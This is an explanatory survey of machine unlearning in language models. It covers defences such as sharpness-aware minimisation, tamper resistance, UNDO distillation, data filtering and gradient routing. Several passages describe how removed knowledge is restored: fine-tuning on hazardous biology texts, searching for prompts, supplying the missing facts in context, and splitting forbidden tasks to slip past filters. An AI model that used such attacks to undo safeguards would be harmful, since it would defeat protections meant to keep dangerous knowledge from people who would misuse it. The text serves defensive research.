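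The team then removed real facts, such as capital cities and book authors, from the 7-billion-weight model OLMo. They could search its training data and count how often the two parts of each fact appeared close together. For the same loss of utility, common facts were harder to remove. In some cases the model stopped answering questions about a common fact but could still judge almost perfectly whether a stated answer was true. Common facts differ from rare ones in other ways too, but the experiment with invented people supports frequency as the cause. This evidence suggests that the woman's address, which appears on one page, should be easier to remove than the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

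Wu and colleagues found that the wording of the training data also matters. They taught one model each fact in a single sentence and another the same facts in several paraphrases. As expected, the second model was better at answering in new wordings, but unlearning also worked better on it. This seems to conflict with the frequency result, since several paraphrases mean more exposure to each fact. But Wu and colleagues paraphrased all the fine-tuning data, including what the model should keep, while Krishnan and colleagues repeated one group more than the others in the same model. A fact may be harder to remove when the model has seen it much more often than other facts, and easier when the model has learned it independently of any one sentence.

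Wu and colleagues suggest that developers write paraphrases and use separate texts for facts they may need to remove. This is possible for a small fine-tuning set but much less practical for billions of web pages. The experiments did not cover pretraining.

### Training the model to withstand small changes

An unlearned model may be easy to reverse because its forget loss is low only at its exact weights and rises steeply around them. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, address this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low nearby. Let θ be the weights and δ a small change to them. The developer chooses θ to minimise

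max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

The maximum stands for an attacker who makes the most damaging change of length ρ or less. For a small ρ, this change is in the direction of the forget loss's gradient g, so the first term is approximately

forget loss(θ) + ρ × ‖g‖

Suppose one solution has a forget loss of 0.10 and a gradient of length 50, and another has a loss of 0.20 and a gradient of length 5. Ordinary training favors the first because its loss is lower. With ρ = 0.01, SAM scores them at 0.60 and 0.25, so it favors the second. SAM must calculate the forget gradient twice at each step, once to find the damaging change and once to update the weights.

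The researchers applied this to NPO on Zephyr-7B, then briefly retrained the unlearned models on a few hazardous biology texts. They also tried four other ways to smooth the loss, two of which are in the table. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scores about 64%, and on MMLU, where it scores about 58%.

| Method | MMLU | Biology, unlearned | After 20 texts | After 60 texts | After 20 texts, three passes |
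| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random noise | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with averaged weights | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

SAM clearly slows relearning and lowers MMLU by only two points more than NPO does, but one pass through 60 texts brings back about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. The size of ρ may explain why the protection runs out. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, a single step can move a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 0.8, roughly 80 times the change SAM trained it to withstand. Raising ρ doesn't solve this, because at 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning itself.

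Fan and colleagues found that SAM also helped when the retraining used unrelated text, such as news stories or school mathematics problems, and when an attacker searched for prompts that would restore the answers. RMU kept more utility but resisted relearning less well. The researchers suggest this is because RMU changes only three layers, while an attacker can retrain every layer of the model.

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates the attacker's training more directly. The developer copies an unlearned model and fine-tunes the copy to recover the forgotten material. The developer then adjusts the unlearned model so that the same fine-tuning would leave the copy's predictions of the answers as uncertain as possible, and repeats this with many simulated attacks. Another term in the loss keeps the model's activations close to their original values, to limit damage to its other abilities.

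*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reports that the method withstands hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and describes it as the first to hold up under the paper's tests. Later results are less favourable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, decided against using TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is difficult to run. They also cite two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's text less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. When Siddiqui and colleagues added it to unlearned image classifiers, it gave them no extra resistance. Shankar and colleagues write that NPO with SAM reportedly matches TAR's robustness and runs much faster.

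### Moving the weights farther away

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved each classifier's weights. Easily reversed methods had moved them only a little, and forgetting generally lasted longer when the weights had moved farther. They also blended the old and new weights in different proportions. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original model and the retrained reference, but not between the original and models produced by easily reversed methods such as SCRUB, which suggests that these methods had left the weights in much the same region as before.

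Researchers tried three ways of moving the model farther from its original weights. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The third trains the model so that a model halfway between the old and new weights performs badly, which separates the two less directly. The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the third was less effective.

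The methods that best resisted the return of forgotten material also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. They were fairly slow too, taking 100 passes through the data compared with 300 for the original training. The tests covered only image classifiers with a precisely known forget set, so they don't show how much noise a language model could tolerate.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) develops the idea by repeatedly mixing the current weights with random ones. Without other training, replacing 10% of every weight with a random value each round would leave only 12% of the original after 20 rounds. Enough rounds would make the weights random again and erase everything the model's owner wanted to keep, so the loss function has to balance this mixing against the model's performance.

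How far a model moves during unlearning is only a crude guide to whether forgotten material will return, because a model can move a long way without changing the weights that matter. *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) instead predicts resistance from whether unlearning changed weights critical to the forget set and spared those needed for the retain set. It proposes pruning, which sets the selected weights to zero. Tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP's cybersecurity questions support this approach. However, the predictor is much better at telling selective edits from methods that change most of the weights than at ranking those broader methods.

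This fits Boglioni and colleagues' results on models whose facts had a known location. In an ordinary model, the developer still has to estimate which weights matter.

### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean also suggests a remedy. A model that starts from random weights can copy another model's behaviour without acquiring its hidden knowledge. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model trains to match a "teacher" model's probability for every possible next token. Developers already use distillation to make smaller models that are cheaper to run.

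Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean or arithmetic with ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned the forgotten skill far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained reference model. The quality of the teacher still mattered, since RMU had suppressed arithmetic less cleanly than another method and its student resisted relearning less.

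Training a fresh student takes about as long as retraining, so the researchers developed a version called UNDO that starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each of the unlearned model's weights, plus a little noise. Distillation then repairs the student until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or completes one pass through the training data. A higher α removes more of the hidden knowledge but lengthens the repair.

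At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. A saving of 20–40% is modest for a method meant to avoid retraining. If the woman has identified her page, the company could pay somewhat more to retrain without it, which would be exact unlearning. UNDO makes more sense for hazardous knowledge, because the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering and retraining requires a decision about every document. It would also cost little extra for a company that was going to distil its model anyway.

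The 60–80% figure comes from small models built for the experiment. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues removed WMDP knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, using α = 0.25. UNDO again slowed relearning, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining. These tests do not yet show that a large commercial model would recover fully at 60–80% of the compute.

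If the unlearned teacher model still gives the woman's address in response to some text in the distillation data, the student model may learn it too. Distillation makes good suppression last longer, but it cannot repair incomplete suppression.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

A developer who knows in advance which topic to exclude can filter it out before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this with hazardous biology in models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract key terms from biology papers. If a document contained at least two of these terms, a small classifier decided whether to remove it. Over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, which kept the filtering below 1% of the compute used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document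 with at least two terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining.

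They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions before any further training. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it had no such effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

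A model that has never learned a subject can still be taught it. The attack used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, and took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could run more steps, and suggest that good training material would be harder to obtain than compute. They also stopped pretraining while the models were still fairly weak, so their results may not hold for much stronger models.

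Filtering depends on finding the relevant documents. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that keeps those documents in the training data but controls which weights can learn from them. In the simplest case, the developer uses a mask to multiply each weight's gradient by 0 or 1, depending on the document. For a document on virology, the mask might be 1 for a chosen block of weights and 0 elsewhere. After training, the developer deletes that block.

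*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a newer version called selective gradient masking. In tests on a bilingual model and on biology articles from Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than filtering did. It also coped with mislabelled documents. In the bilingual test, very little of what the model learned from undiscovered documents leaked into the weights that the developer would keep. The method resisted adversarial fine-tuning, but it needs more training compute to reach the same level of ability.

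All these methods require the developer to choose the topic before training. That suits a developer who already knows that virology is a concern. It does not help the woman who asks for erasure a year later, because her page has already influenced weights throughout the model, and filtering it out would mean retraining. The company could have protected her by removing all street addresses before training, but that would not help people who want other information erased. Sharding, by contrast, lets the company prepare for deletions without predicting what people will want deleted.

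Some leading developers say they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, but found that none gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Because these statements are about filtering, they aren't evidence that the companies rely on unlearning after training.

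### Telling the model what it has forgotten

Even a model that has truly lost some knowledge can use it again if someone supplies it in the prompt. Language models can follow a new definition or solve a new kind of task from a description, an ability called in-context learning. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this limits how well even exact unlearning can control harmful content.

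Their example is a model that has learned the concepts of ears, tails, stripes, size and galloping, and has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can describe a big, striped cat under any name, and the model can reason about it as before. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove stripes as well, and the model would lose the concept of a zebra. Similarly, a model that has lost the word "bomb" but retains enough chemistry might work out how to make one from a description of its properties.

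The argument rests on two claims: that a model can use information it receives, and that it can use what it still knows to work out what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues have good evidence for the first. Their filtered models did well on 1,000 hazardous biology questions when given passages that contained the answers. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the passage, so the test measured reading comprehension more than reasoning. For the second claim, Shumailov and colleagues offer examples but no experiment. Such inference presumably becomes more of a problem as models get better at reasoning, and less of one when success depends on precise facts that nobody can derive.

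The woman's address is that kind of fact. If her town has 100,000 addresses, identifying hers takes about 17 bits of information, and general knowledge of streets or houses can't supply them. The information has to come from the prompt, and a user who can include the full address already has it. If the prompt only narrows the address down to a street with 40 houses, a model that never saw her page has a 1 in 40 chance of guessing the number. Shumailov and colleagues therefore exclude privacy from their argument.

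Some private facts are easier to work out. A model might infer a man's employer from his profession and the small town where he lives, without being given the answer. A model with a search tool could also find the woman's address if the page were still online. She would then need the website to take the page down, because removing the address from the model's weights would not stop the search from finding it.

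Suppressing a topic can help where removing it does not. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models had difficulty with the hazardous questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the combinations held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages containing the answers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. These filters have limits too, because a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, and a refusal may reveal which recipe is dangerous.

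### When the same knowledge is useful and dangerous

Removing hazardous knowledge more completely can make the model worse at legitimate work. A programmer repairing a security flaw needs to know how an attacker would exploit it, and making a vaccine requires much of the biology behind a dangerous virus. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) identifies such dual-use knowledge as a main reason unlearning cannot be a complete solution for AI safety.

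*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also warns that unlearning may conflict with other safety measures. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that point to a related problem with filtering. Models trained on data without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered models, even after both had safety training. One explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not to precise scientific knowledge, because that comes from a small part of the training data. This hypothesis would explain why filtering worked in their own experiments.

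In-context learning can also make removal less of a burden on legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could filter hazardous biology out of the model and give approved researchers access to a separate database. The model could then draw on the relevant papers when a virologist needed them, but the material would be unavailable to other users. This would not work for a model with published weights, because anyone who downloaded it could connect it to their own database.
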